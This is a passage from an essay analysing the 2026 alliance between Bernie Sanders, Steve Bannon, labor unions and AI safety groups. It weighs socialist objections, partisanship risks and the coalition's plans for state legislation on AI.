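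Sanders's program centers on unions, which Bannon rarely mentions in his public case on AI. The October 2025 report called for more than doubling union membership and for letting workers elect at least 45 percent of the directors of large companies. Workers with that much power could demand a say over new software, which unions already seek in their contracts. Bannon talks about wages, trade and immigration. According to the staff report, the president he supports has ended collective bargaining rights for a million federal workers.

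### The socialist objection

Some socialists consider that record reason enough to refuse a shared platform. In the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), Joseph Kishore argues that Sanders and the union leaders gave political legitimacy to the "fascist right" and diverted workers' anger from Trump. He points to Amy Kremer, another speaker, whose earlier organization held the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, before the attack on the Capitol. Kremer's current group, Humans First, employs Alex McCoy, who recruits on the left, so the kind of alliance Kishore rejects already exists within one organization.

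Kishore also objects to the funding of the host, the Future of Life Institute. He writes that it started with $10 million from Musk in 2015 and received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, in 2021. Speakers who denounced oligarchs were therefore guests of an organization funded by very rich men. But the institute's positions don't obviously serve those donors, since it has called for a ban on what Musk's own AI company is trying to build.

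At the Assembly, Sanders answered that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. That is a better argument for agreeing on policy than for sharing a stage, since politicians can vote together without appearing together, as senators did in 2025 when they rejected a ban on state AI laws. Appearing together needs some further benefit to justify it, most plausibly news coverage and encouragement for conservatives who doubt claims that the danger is a hoax.

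The alliance's benefits and harms fall on different people. Democrats already view AI negatively, so Sanders's supporters learn little from seeing him with Bannon. Immigrant union members have reason to feel betrayed when their leaders appear beside politicians who campaign for mass deportation. The alliance is therefore worthwhile for labor only if it persuades Bannon's audience, and nobody has published a measurement of whether it has.

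### The fear of partisanship

Safety advocates have a different reason for caution. Their cause depends on Republican votes and could suffer if voters come to see it as Sanders's. Elizabeth Warren added to that risk by backing a pause the day after the Assembly. A Republican senator who might accept testing rules could find them harder to defend alongside a 50 percent tax on AI stock. Leicht's own fears about a popular movement are not mainly about party.

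Bannon's involvement partly protects the alliance from being labeled partisan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasting that AI is the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck are "fighting for the same thing." But a bill needs votes from the middle of each party as well as its wings, and Speaker Mike Johnson has ruled out a moratorium.

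Staying out of popular politics has not made the safety movement look neutral either. Effective altruism, a charitable movement, funded much early safety research. Transformer quotes a former Biden official as saying that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren," while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil."

### The case for people with everyday worries

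Transformer's main argument is that the movement is too small to win alone. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, many with signs only insiders would understand. An AI-generated image of the protest showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS." McCoy thinks people will turn out in large numbers over jobs, children, surveillance and data centers, which he calls the symptoms. He sees the disease as a group of billionaires who answer to nobody, and thinks a safety movement without allies can never match their money and influence.

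Transformer also argues that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about the existential risk of AI. Many people online cheered the attack. The article cites decades of climate activism that did not produce the violence one might have expected. The comparison is imprecise, but it answers advocates who think a quiet campaign is safer.

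I find McCoy's diagnosis persuasive about power but much less so about control. A government takeover of the AI companies would remove the billionaires, but the government's engineers could still build a system they couldn't shut down. Safety advocates who adopt his account would need to keep asking for limits on the models themselves, like those in Sanders's bill. Otherwise, the alliance could win public ownership without addressing their main fear.

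The Assembly was also an invitation-only meeting of leaders, so it couldn't show whether ordinary workers would join. According to Kishore, the organizers used it to start a coalition of more than 50 organizations and a "freeze AI" campaign, which called a national walkout for October 20. He also reports that Humans First was running a 35-stop bus tour against data centers. Unions have the members that such a campaign needs, but Shuler can't commit all 65 unions in her federation, and Mills Rodrigo finds that many of them see reasons to back the industry. Gruenberg (2026), in *State of the Unions*, quotes Shuler as saying that workers are "sick and tired of both parties," and that frustration may make a cross-party campaign easier for her members to accept.

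The new coalition plans to focus on the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. This avoids most of the disagreements between Sanders and Bannon, since states can't sign a treaty with China or issue a presidential order. Unions have already won state laws on automated firing, and Republican governors have defended their states' right to pass such laws. The safety groups will have to persuade their new partners to put rules for dangerous models in the same bills.
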